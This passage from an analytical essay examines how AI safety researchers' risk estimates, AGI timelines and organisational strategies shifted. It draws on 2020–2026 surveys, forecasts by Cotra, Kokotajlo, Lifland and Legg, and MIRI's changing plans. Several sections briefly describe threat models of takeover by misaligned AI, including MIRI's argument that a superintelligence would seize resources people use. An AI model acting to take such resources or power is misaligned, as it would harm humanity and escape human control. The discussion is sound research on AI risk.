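Evan Hubinger's answer is more useful here because he described a change in what he thought was worth doing. He defended MIRI's early theoretical work, arguing that there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on at the time. By the interview, he thought the best work was all empirical. A researcher in that position could have predicted years earlier that she would switch to experiments once good models existed. McLean did not ask whether Hubinger or anyone else had made such a prediction.

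Daniel Filan suggested that the field's expectations might change again. He recalled that many people had once expected the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) to look like AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and wondered whether they were now making the same mistake about language models. He was inclined to think that AGI would differ from language models about as much as language models differ from AlphaGo.

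### The 2026 summit

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) reports a survey of people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. The organisers collected the answers in February 2026 and published those of the 59 people who consented. They did not say how many people they had asked.

The median respondent gave a 25 per cent chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The mean was 34 per cent, and answers ranged from 5 to 95. The median respondent saw an even chance of AGI by 2033, and half gave a year between 2031 and 2036. AGI here meant AI that could do more than 90 per cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people.

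The organisers then asked whether people working on existential risks should direct more or fewer resources to each of several dangers "on the current margin". The scale ran from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). The highest average, +0.78, was for AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize power and perhaps set up a permanent authoritarian state. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more resources directed to it. The average for takeover by misaligned AI was −0.14, a slight preference for fewer resources.

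Respondents also chose, from a list of 14 kinds of work, up to three that they thought most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States ranked highest. Only 15 per cent of respondents chose technical safety research, which put it tenth. If everyone had picked three options at random, about 21 per cent would have chosen it.

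### Why wanting more work on a danger does not rank it first

The question was about where the next unit of money or effort should go, so these answers don't show that human misuse of obedient AI had replaced misaligned AI as the field's main fear. Suppose a respondent thinks that misaligned AI makes up 70 per cent of the danger and human takeover 30 per cent, and that 95 per cent of the field's effort already goes to misaligned AI. She could reasonably want the next grant to go to work on human takeover, because the best cheap projects there probably haven't been done yet. She might also think that misaligned AI is the greater danger but that more money would do little to reduce it.

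The 2020 survey asked respondents what they thought would have gone wrong, but not what anyone should do about it, as one of its organisers explained in a comment. A respondent could therefore have put 50 per cent on misaligned AI then and asked for slightly less work on it in the 2026 survey without changing her mind about anything.

Respondents may also have read the 2026 question in two ways. One commenter, Jan, guessed that some had asked for more of everything, while others had assumed a fixed budget and felt obliged to cut something. An average across both groups is hard to interpret, especially when the score is as close to zero as −0.14.

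The slight lean against work on misaligned AI came almost entirely from people who expected AGI after 2032. Those who expected it by 2032 leaned towards more such work. If this reflects how individuals reason, a researcher's priorities may change whenever her timeline does, and she would also have to consider how far her timeline might move when predicting what she will want to work on in three years. But the two groups may be different kinds of people, and we can't rule that out with a survey taken only once.

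A similar survey by Justen, Base and Li (2023), also of the Centre for Effective Altruism, provides no baseline for these results. They received answers from 19 of 54 AI safety experts. They too asked what the field needed more of "on the margin", but their questions were about kinds of people, and information security experts came first. They advised readers to treat the results as the opinions of experts whom experienced staff at the Centre knew well.

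### Selection and shared reading

The strongest criticism of the 2026 survey came from Jan, who objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular set of views. The organisers had then recommended several memos by well-known members of this group, some of which argued for more attention to AI-enabled human takeover, before polling the attendees and presenting the results as what leaders in AI safety believed. Jan estimated that the people invited represented perhaps 30 per cent of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

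The organiser who replied partly agreed, accepting that the agenda had featured talks on human takeover, that some of the most popular memos had stressed it, and that some people had filled in the survey after reading them. But the organiser said that the team had recommended particular memos only at the start and had soon begun ranking them by attendees' votes, and that memos about the risks from aligned AI had done very well. The organiser also thought that many people had probably answered before reading much, but did not have full data on this.

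If the memos persuaded people, the survey recorded a real change in their priorities. But a view picked up from a reading list a week earlier may not last, and it would be strongest in a poll taken just before the meeting. The organisers could check whether the memos affected the results by comparing people who answered before they went out with people who answered afterwards.

Another commenter listed five groups that the organisers might have missed, each with distinct views, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five had been "decently" represented. The commenter was more concerned that the survey averaged the few people who lead opinion in each group with the many who don't.

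Selection affects the other surveys too. In Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, Scott Alexander pointed out that people who thought the subject was silly might not have responded to earlier surveys of AI experts. A survey of people who have chosen to work on AI risk is not sent to most sceptics in the first place.

### Whether the views moved, or the samples and questions

| Survey | Answers | Question about overall risk | Median |
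|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues, August 2020 | 75 of 135 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10 per cent |
| Bensinger, May 2021 | 44 of about 117 | Future drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems don't do what their deployers intend | 30 per cent |
| AE Studio, 2024 | about 125, open call | None reported | None |
| Summit, February 2026 | 59, total unknown | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25 per cent |

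The medians of 10, 30 and 25 per cent do not form a trend, because the three questions differ. The 2026 question includes nuclear war and pandemics, which the other two include only if AI is involved. However, it stops at 2100 and counts only extinction and the loss of human control.

A survey from later in 2026 shows how much results can depend on who is asked. CaML (2026), a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, put the same statements to 14 chosen researchers and to readers of an online forum in *What is the alignment community thinking*. One statement was that, at the margin, work on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) matters more than work on existential risks. On a scale from −5 to +5, the researchers averaged +1.2 and the forum readers −1.2. Howie Lempel commented that about five of the 14 researchers seemed to work mainly on animal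 welfare or digital minds, and CaML agreed that its panel was unusually focused on s-risks. If the panel had answered one year and the forum readers the next, opinion would have appeared to reverse.

Vague wording could have a similar effect. A reader commented on CaML's *Community polls on alignment controversies II* that his answers could go from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on how CaML defined terms such as "post-AGI" and "animal suffering".

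Researchers probably did start paying more attention to the human misuse of aligned AI. The summit's organisers report broad agreement in attendees' memos that the concentration of power and permanent authoritarian rule could matter as much as alignment and deserved far more attention. In McLean's interviews two or three years earlier, interviewees had raised these worries less often than takeover by misaligned AI. But the attendees treated the two dangers as comparable rather than putting misuse first, and the respondents of 2020 had already attributed a substantial share of the danger to war and misuse. Researchers may have changed their minds much more about what to work on than about how dangerous misaligned AI is.

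Repeating the 2020 question with the same 75 people would help to settle this, but none of the later surveys did so.

### Whether anyone predicted their own later answers

None of the four surveys reports a question about how much people expected their own answers to change, and neither do the 2023 survey by Justen and colleagues, McLean's interviews or CaML's polls.

Some respondents indicated that their answers might change. In the 2020 survey, people rated their confidence in their probabilities from 0, for answers chosen at random, to 6, for probabilities as certain as those of a fair die, and the median rating was 2. Many of Bensinger's respondents added, without being asked, that their numbers were uncertain or unstable, or that they might give different ones if they thought for longer. These respondents don't seem to believe that they have reached their final view. But they did not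 say how far they might move, and people can easily plan a career around a number they consider unstable.

In 2020, the median respondent gave 20 per cent to "other scenarios". According to Clarke and colleagues, most of the other scenarios that respondents described in comments had no public write-up. Researchers had therefore given a fair amount of weight to dangers that the field had barely discussed. AI-enabled human takeover, the danger that received the most support in 2026, would have counted in 2020 as misuse, which was already on the list, rather than as one of the "other scenarios".

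AE Studio asked alignment researchers to predict what their colleagues thought at the time. Respondents correctly predicted which research directions their colleagues would find promising. Most did not expect AGI within five years but wrongly thought their colleagues did. They also expected colleagues to see AI capabilities work and alignment work as incompatible, but most colleagues did not. A researcher who misjudges what her colleagues think now may also misjudge how much they could influence her later, although AE Studio did not test this.

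In 2017 Bensinger predicted that at least 80 per cent of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the chance of a permanent and drastic loss of value from unsolved technical safety problems above 10 per cent. When he asked a similar question in 2021, 11 of the 19 respondents from those organisations did so, or 58 per cent. If the true share had been 80 per cent, a random sample of 19 would have produced a result that low only about one time in 40, though his respondents were not a random sample. He thought that the field had probably changed since 2017, but also that his original claim might have been wrong. Nobody had surveyed those researchers in 2017, so he could not tell how much of the gap came from each.

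## Individual forecasts of the date of AGI, 2020 to 2026

None of the surveys of safety researchers surveyed the same people twice, but a few people have published dated forecasts of AGI over several years, usually with reasons. Their records show how far each person's view moved. However, these people like forecasting in public and may revise their numbers more often than most alignment researchers do.

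### Ajeya Cotra's move from 2050 to 2040

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, shared a draft report known as "Bio Anchors". She used estimates of the human brain's computing power to work out how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, meaning one with an effect at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. She then estimated when somebody could afford to train it. Her median date was about 2050, and she gave a 15 per cent chance by 2036.

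Two years later her median was about 2040, and she gave a 35 per cent chance by 2036. Her forecast changed mainly because she now required less of the system. In 2020 she had pictured one that could do nearly everything a scientist working remotely can do. By 2022 she thought automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest of science. She had also found that her figure for how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 was nearly ten times too low. News played a smaller part, although progress on some benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) had been faster than forecasters predicted. Like some participants in the 2023 experiment, she had changed her mind mostly by thinking about the question for longer.

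Her 2020 forecast was so wide that a ten-year move in its median is less large than it sounds. Half of her probability lay between about 2032 and 2064. Her new median of 2040 fell at roughly the 25th percentile of her old distribution, if we interpolate between the chances she had given for 2036 and 2050. If she had learned the true date in 2022, her old distribution gave it an even chance of being at least that many percentiles from the old median. The rise from 15 to 35 per cent was also consistent with the averaging rule, which allowed her to give such a rise a chance of up to 43 per cent.

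Cotra also wrote in 2022 that her numbers would probably be volatile and that significant movements wouldn't surprise her. She said that even in 2020 she would have given meaningfully different numbers on different days. She wasn't treating 2040 as her final view, but we can't score her prediction because she didn't say how large a movement would surprise her.

She was less sure whether she had moved far enough. A bigger change would make her earlier forecast look less reasonable, which gave her a motive to hold back. On the other hand, most of her friends believed in short timelines, and people had constantly criticized hers as too long but rarely as too short.

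Her forecast has moved again since. A later comment seems to imply roughly even odds by 2031 or 2032, but for a milestone well short of transformative AI, so we can't measure the change by subtracting one date from the other. Most of the premises in her 2020 report were right. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits the report with correctly expecting larger models to keep getting better and with predicting the AI boom, but judges its headline date in the 2050s no longer plausible.

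### Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland

Kokotajlo and Lifland work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note explaining that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

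The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the two men's past forecasts. The group now defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The figures for April 2026 include the shift of about a year and a half that the group reported in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
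|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | unknown |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | unknown |
| November 2020 | 2030 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

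Kokotajlo's first two dates are later guesses based on the 30 and then 40 per cent chance he had given to human-level AI by 2040. His date from November 2020 was for a "point of no return", which could come before AGI, so some of the 20-year jump during 2020 may reflect a change in what he was forecasting. But he also recalls replacing the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet model at about that time with ones he thought more accurate, and getting a median of around 2030, about two decades earlier than hers.

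In July 2022, Lifland moved his forecast ten years earlier because he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, one of mathematics and one of general knowledge. He has a record of his forecast dates but no longer remembers exactly why he moved to 2038, or to 2035 a few months later, though he thinks the move to 2035 came at least partly from spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. During 2025 he moved his forecast later after correcting errors in the group's forecasting model, then later again when a new model produced a slower forecast.

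Several newspapers made the 2025 changes look larger than they were by comparing the old most likely year, 2027, with a new median. The forecasts allow for AGI taking decades, so their medians fall later than their most likely years, and part of the apparent change came from switching measures. From April 2025 to January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years later and Lifland's about three and a half.

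Between January 2024 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved about three and a half years later. Some of that move was close to automatic, like the drift on questions with a deadline. If he had started out giving AGI the same chance of arriving each year, as long as it hadn't arrived already, two years without it would have moved his median two years later. Under that assumption, he should have put the chance of two years without AGI at about two in three. His real distribution was surely a different shape, but anyone who forecasts a near date has to expect to postpone it somewhat.

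Lifland's earlier shift is harder to call routine. In 2021 he gave transformative AI a little over a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2036. By April 2025 he gave AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2031. Suppose he would have put the chance of arrival by 2031 at no more than 10 per cent in 2021. To be consistent, he could then have allowed at most a one in five chance that he would ever raise that estimate to 50 per cent. One person's shift doesn't prove anything, and the milestones differ somewhat, but his new median was near the early edge of his old range, while Cotra's had stayed well inside hers.

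### The surprise of November 2026

For most of these moves nobody knows what the forecaster would have thought possible beforehand. For one of them a number exists.

At the start of 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable quantities were progressing at roughly 65 per cent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. By April both had moved their AGI forecasts earlier, mainly because AI coding systems had improved faster than they expected.

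In August the AI Futures Project reported slightly shorter timelines and said it felt "somewhat more confident". It now had three ways of estimating when AI would fully automate coding, based on the length of tasks that models can complete, on how much AI speeds up programmers, and on company revenue. All three gave similar dates, which struck Kokotajlo because he had chosen the inputs without calculating what dates they would produce. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since the same few people guessed the inputs for all three. The group acknowledged that it might have been unconsciously biased towards confirming its existing views.

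Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up of that size by November had been less than 4 per cent even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the group's.

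The group's forecasts changed a lot in response. In August Kokotajlo had given even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. Roughly, this means AI so capable that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than stop using it. In November everyone who wrote the update thought it would probably arrive during 2027. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

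This group makes dozens of predictions, so it should expect a one-in-25 event now and then. METR also said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate wouldn't surprise it, so the true speed-up may be smaller. But the whole model depends on the pace of AI-driven research, so a miss there matters more than a miss on, say, public opinion. This miss is the best evidence in these records that forecasters who expected to keep changing their minds still underestimated the chance of a large change soon.

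The group had tried to allow for its own mistakes. In August Lifland set his date for automated coding later than the model's, to allow for unknown errors in it. Brendan Halstead, a colleague, cut the model's 70 per cent chance of automated coding by January 2030 to 60 per cent, partly for the same reason. Both treated the unknown as a likely cause of delay, although allowing for unknown errors would normally make early dates more likely as well as late ones. Lifland had some grounds for this, because a similar adjustment in 2025 had worked well, but the next big surprise favoured earlier dates.

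### Shane Legg's unchanged date

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, looks like a counterexample, because the centre of his forecast hardly moved in fifteen years. At the end of 2011 he wrote that he was once again leaving his forecast for human-level AI unchanged, with an average date of 2028 and a most likely year of 2025. In November 2026 he gave "minimal AGI" a better than even chance of arriving before 2028, provisionally 65 per cent.

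But Legg's uncertainty about the date must have shrunk a great deal. In 2011 he spread his probability over decades, and by late 2026 about two thirds of it was on dates in the next 13 months or earlier. The two forecasts may also be about different things. Minimal AGI is, roughly, AI that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, and it is hard to tell whether Legg meant the same by human-level AI in 2011. A forecaster can keep the same date by changing the definition, perhaps without noticing.

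If the definition did stay fixed, Legg's steadiness is impressive. Fifteen years without AGI would by themselves have pushed the average later, so other evidence must have cancelled this out. But many people made predictions in 2011, and people remember Legg's because it now looks good, so his example tells us little about how steady a person should expect to be.

### Forecasters who move together

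A comparison of individual timelines, posted online in April 2026, covers people who had given at least two dates for AGI and some indication of their uncertainty. They all meant something close to AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. In 2023 and 2024 most of them moved their forecasts earlier. During 2025 most of those who changed their forecasts, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, moved them later. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, was the only one to move his earlier that year. Between January and April 2026 everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier.

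The comparison's creator acknowledged its weaknesses. The forecasters defined AGI differently from each other, and some changed their own definition between forecasts. One date might be for a superhuman programmer and another for the automation of 99 per cent of remote work. The chart also rounds the time each forecast was made to one of four points, so a forecast from August 2025 counts as late 2025. People stated their uncertainty in so many ways that the creator had to guess many of the ranges. These problems probably affect the size of a person's move more than its direction.

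The unanimous shift is weaker evidence that the new direction is right because the forecasts were not fully independent. These people read the same announcements, watch the same charts and read each other. When Kokotajlo moved his forecast to the end of 2029 in August 2025, he cited a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt had just revised his own view in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). Kokotajlo's February 2025 revision followed an argument developed by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic. A year and a half later, he based one of his main inputs for the speed of coding progress partly on deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

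This overlap can make averaging forecasts less useful than people expect. If ten forecasters' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, averaging their forecasts removes about as much error as averaging 1.2 independent ones, and the tenth forecaster's agreement adds almost nothing.

Sharing evidence doesn't make people agree on the date, either. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts were about four years apart at the end of 2025 and still were in April 2026, after both had moved by a year and a half. After the August update, a reader pointed out that their forecasts weren't converging even as the predicted dates approached, and Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. The two had been reacting to the news in much the same way from different starting points.

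### Whether the moves were foreseeable

Lifland moved his AGI forecast earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, from 2060 to 2031. Chance could explain this run, even though it looks like a repeated failure to learn from earlier revisions. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, five in a row would go in the same direction one time in 16, so a group of a dozen or so forecasters would probably include someone with such a run. Stronger evidence of a mistake would be that Lifland, or anyone else, could have predicted the direction of his next move at the time. Someone who bet in April 2025 that his sixth move would also be earlier would have lost, because his next two moves were to later dates.

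There is a reasonable case that forecasters could have anticipated the changes they made in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the changes but says many forecasters should have made them months earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a faster internal pace for some time, and he asks what people had expected METR to find when it looked inside Anthropic. In April, the AI Futures Project had noted that company researchers it respected were predicting automated AI research sooner than it was, and with growing conviction. It said it gave such claims some weight, but not too much.

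Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) gives this argument some support. He compared forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters had expected much too little progress and AI experts somewhat too little, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Anyone who expected the leaders' six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well. Todd says he also underestimated progress, although critics had accused him in March 2025 of believing the companies' hype.

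This rule was harder to find at the time than it looks in hindsight. In 2025, a forecaster would have had to decide how much to discount claims from people with products to sell, while most careful forecasters were moving their dates later. Nearly everybody was too slow for eighteen months, but that may have been one shared mistake about one burst of progress, so it can't establish a persistent bias. Still, the companies' claims were public before METR's report, and a forecaster who moved her date by several years after reading it had presumably thought those claims unlikely to be true. If she had expected the report to confirm them, she should already have moved most of the way.

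Other people thought the forecasters had now gone too far. Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier article, but within weeks he had grown less comfortable with that position, as he explains in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). He suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of the acceleration. Mowshowitz also worries that some people are overreacting. The same person can ignore a trend for months and then overshoot when a striking report arrives, so the two complaints are compatible. In Augenblick and Rabin's terms, she would move more than her learning justified, and she would probably have to move back.

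### Why a good year of forecasts may settle little

The accuracy of people's short-term forecasts might show whose timeline to trust. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested this with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, which had asked 421 people to forecast AI progress during 2025. Most of the forecasters were early in their careers. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 90 per cent expected this by 2040.

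As a group, the forecasters did well on benchmarks. Their median forecast was almost exactly right for a set of machine-learning research problems and for a very hard mathematics test, where they predicted 40 per cent and the best model scored 40.7. It was too high for a test of software repairs (a forecast of 88 per cent against an actual score of 80.9) and too low for tests of computer use (60 against 72.6) and cybersecurity (62 against 82). Their median forecast for the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by the end of 2025 was much too low, at $16 billion against an actual $30.4 billion.

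People who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those with longer timelines did slightly better, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Some results were above the median forecast and others were below it, so predicting higher scores helped on some questions and hurt on others.

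The comparison leaves out the people who disagree most, because hardly anyone in the survey thought such machines were many decades away. Ninety per cent of the forecasters expected them by 2040, so about four fifths of the "long" group expected them in the 2030s.

Even a survey that included such people might not have told them apart. Someone can have a long timeline because she expects benchmark scores to rise slowly, or because she expects them to rise fast but thinks they are weak evidence about real work. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that AGI is several decades away. They differ crucially on how well benchmarks measure progress towards AGI. Benchmark tasks tend to be tidy and give quick feedback, while a real research project can involve millions of lines of code and several jobs running at once. If both men predict next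 year's scores correctly, neither has a reason to move his AGI forecast towards the other's.

Tadepalli makes the same point about METR's report. Many people with long timelines accept that AI may soon automate AI research, but doubt that it will then quickly master everything else, because collecting data in other fields takes time. The report covers only the automation of AI research, so a forecaster whose date depends on how fast AI masters other fields could believe every figure in it without changing her timeline. Someone who thinks that mastery would follow almost automatically would have to change theirs by years.

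## How the Machine Intelligence Research Institute changed its plans

Giving up an organisation's main plan is harder than revising a forecast, because the organisation has to tell its donors and staff that years of their money and work went into something that didn't succeed. MIRI has changed its main plan several times since Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, and it has usually explained why in public.

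An organisation can also change course because new people arrive, without anyone changing their mind. One employee, commenting on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, called MIRI "nearly a ship of Theseus", after the ship whose owners replaced every plank. But Yudkowsky has been there from the start, and he has written at length about his early mistakes.

### Racing nanotechnology

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed building a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person and redesign itself until it was more intelligent. He wanted to finish by 2010, preferably by 2005, because he expected nanotechnology (machinery built at the scale of molecules) to make possible a war that could kill everyone. He intended the AI to arrive first and prevent such a war.

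Yudkowsky thought a private team probably couldn't do this fast enough alone, so the plan began with free AI tools that made software cheaper to write. He hoped companies would adopt them and an industry would grow around them. He expected some public opposition and wanted supporters to be ready to fight or evade regulation of AI. If American law became too inconvenient, the project could move to Australia or China.

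Yudkowsky called 2010 a probable deadline, not the most likely year of success, but he was less careful about his own future, writing that "I intend to spend my life making it real." In May 2000, he announced in a message headed *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived."

By April 2001 at the latest, he had added a note that much of the plan was obsolete. He now thought a small private team might be able to design the AI without an industry or volunteers, and he kept the original strategy as a fallback in case that proved too hard. He still wanted to build the AI as fast as possible.

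### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, recalls in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) that the founders wanted to speed up AI because they assumed that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. Yudkowsky had argued for this in 1997, and he explained what was wrong with his argument in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008).

The argument was that life either has a meaning or doesn't. If it doesn't, no outcome is better than any other, so we can ignore that possibility when choosing what to do. If it does, people have failed to agree on what the meaning is, so we should build something intelligent enough to find it. The argument implied that anyone who warned that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity must think either that doing so was right or that nothing was right. Yudkowsky later thought the mistake was to assume that any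 mind that worked out what was right would necessarily do it.

His first doubt came in 2000, according to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, another of his 2008 essays. It occurred to him that people might want an AI not to kill them even if life were meaningless. Brian Atkins, who funded the institute, presumably would. Yudkowsky saw this as a small flaw in an otherwise perfect argument and began to design a backup morality that programmers could give an AI in case it didn't discover one for itself. In June 2001 he published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, on how to design a benevolent AI.

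The backup helped change his mind, because he had to think in detail about how an AI could come to have any morality at all. But it also let him keep the original plan for another two years. He later thought that admitting the mistake in small steps had prolonged it, because after each step he could repair the plan instead of giving it up.

In late 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky realised that his 1997 proposals could have killed everyone. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he writes that he had failed to update his beliefs for six years, and that he had to stop and admit he didn't know how to build a safe AI. He had put this off partly because researchers in his field lost status if they said they weren't ready to write code.

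Before then, he had acknowledged that he might be making a fundamental mistake and had given reasons for accepting the risk, but the possibility had never felt real to him. If someone had asked him in 2000 whether his views might change, he might well have said yes and carried on as before.

Yudkowsky gave this account from memory, which he says he doesn't trust, and he didn't want to reread his old writing. The plan from 2000 supports part of it. He wrote in the plan that the AI would improve itself until it could "decide what to do next", and he named nanotechnology as the technology most likely to wipe out humanity. But the plan can't confirm why he changed his mind.

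### The mathematics of agents

Around 2003 MIRI turned from building AI to the problem of making it safe. Bourgon writes that from about 2006 to 2012 MIRI mainly tried to build communities of people interested in clear thinking and in threats to humanity's survival. In 2013 it began to concentrate on mathematics.

The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) describes the threat model behind this work. A superintelligent system with almost any goal would have a reason to take the resources people are using, because more resources would make its goal easier to achieve. It could therefore be dangerous without hating people or craving power. MIRI thought theorists could start work at once and make safe systems easier to design later, according to the introduction reprinted in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*.

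The standard mathematics of decision-making describes something quite unlike a real AI. It suits a chess program, which reasons about a board that is separate from it, has known rules and is simple enough to describe completely. A real AI is a small part of the world it acts in, so it can't hold a complete description of that world. It also has to reason about itself and any improved version it might build. MIRI's mathematicians wanted to work out what good reasoning would mean for such a system.

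One result, called logical induction, concerned uncertainty about mathematics. Ordinary probability theory describes an ideal reasoner who knows everything that follows from what she knows. She can't be unsure about a digit of pi that nobody has calculated, because the definition of pi settles it. A real reasoner might sensibly give each digit from 0 to 9 a one in ten chance until she calculates it. Logical induction is a precise theory of how to assign such probabilities, and nobody had been able to write such a theory a few years earlier.

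Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, explained in *2018 Update* that the aim of such results was "deconfusion", which he described as becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. MIRI didn't expect engineers to use the results directly. Yudkowsky had compared the state of alignment to trying to land on the Moon before anyone understood calculus or Newtonian mechanics. Engineers in that position would need the physics before they could use a better rocket.

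But it's hard to tell whether such work is succeeding. Soares conceded that people had to judge its progress mostly from abstract arguments, with little support from practical demonstrations. MIRI never announced that the mathematical work had failed, and still supported it on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022. The employee who commented on the fundraiser called the work a "slam dunk" for its time because it produced ideas that other researchers now use. Bourgon wrote that the whole field, including MIRI, had made little progress compared with what safe superintelligence would probably require. These judgments are compatible, since the mathematicians could have answered good questions without getting close to a safe AI.

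### The research directions of 2017

In 2017 MIRI added a second programme, which became its main focus. MIRI was still trying to become less confused, but it would now write software to test its ideas. The most ambitious part was a search for an alternative to gradient descent, the method that produces today's AI systems by making a huge number of small adjustments to reduce a program's errors. Nobody designs the inner workings of these systems, and Soares thought they would be too opaque to align. He wanted a method that was just as broadly useful but produced systems people could understand.

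In November 2018, Soares was hopeful about this research. He wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon", and that some colleagues hoped it might eventually give them a way to work on every basic alignment problem. He also called it "blue sky" research and claimed only that it had a chance of working.

MIRI decided at the same time to keep most of its results private. Researchers reported that they thought more freely when they didn't have to worry that publishing an idea might help someone build dangerous AI. Soares also expected that MIRI would later be better able to judge what to release. Keeping results private sensibly left room for MIRI to change its mind, since publication can't be undone. But it also gave outsiders less chance to find mistakes, as Soares acknowledged.

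He was equally clear that MIRI would not try to influence other people. He argued that much of the activity inspired by worries about AGI was already outreach of some kind, and that MIRI was better at research.

By December 2019, MIRI felt it was making steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. They had also been going too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported less concrete progress than expected.

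About 25 months had passed since Soares wrote that nobody expected the research to die soon. "Soon" is vague, and some colleagues still hoped to rescue parts of the programme, but MIRI's leaders had clearly expected it to last longer. MIRI had also expanded to pursue the programme, and its staff was largest in the year it gave the programme up. Some employees left as a result.

The failure didn't make MIRI's leaders more optimistic about other people's approaches. That is consistent, because one plan's failure doesn't make other plans more likely to work. But having misjudged their own programme, they had some reason to be less sure of their judgments about other people's.

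Bourgon gave a wide range for MIRI's 2021 budget, $6 million to $7.5 million, because he thought large shifts in strategy were more likely than usual in the coming year. This is the clearest prediction of change in MIRI's documents, but he made it just after the old plan had failed, when anyone would have expected a new one.

### Turning to governments and the public

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan and explaining why it thought the situation was so bad. In 2023 it made policy and public communication its main priorities. It now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understood far better how to make it safe.

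Bourgon gives two reasons for the change. MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. It had also become more hopeful about governments, because the public and policymakers took the danger more seriously than it had expected. At a US Senate forum Bourgon attended that year, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking everyone how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was. Bourgon writes that at the beginning of 2023, MIRI would not have predicted that level of interest.

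He thought policy efforts were very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to than any other plan he knew of. If governments wouldn't agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them to prepare the laws and technology for an "off switch" so they could impose a halt later. Yudkowsky and Soares also hoped people could use the time gained to enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to the smarter people this produced.

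One person at MIRI disagreed with the decision. In a footnote, they argued that research was still MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and that technical evidence would persuade officials and AI companies better than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

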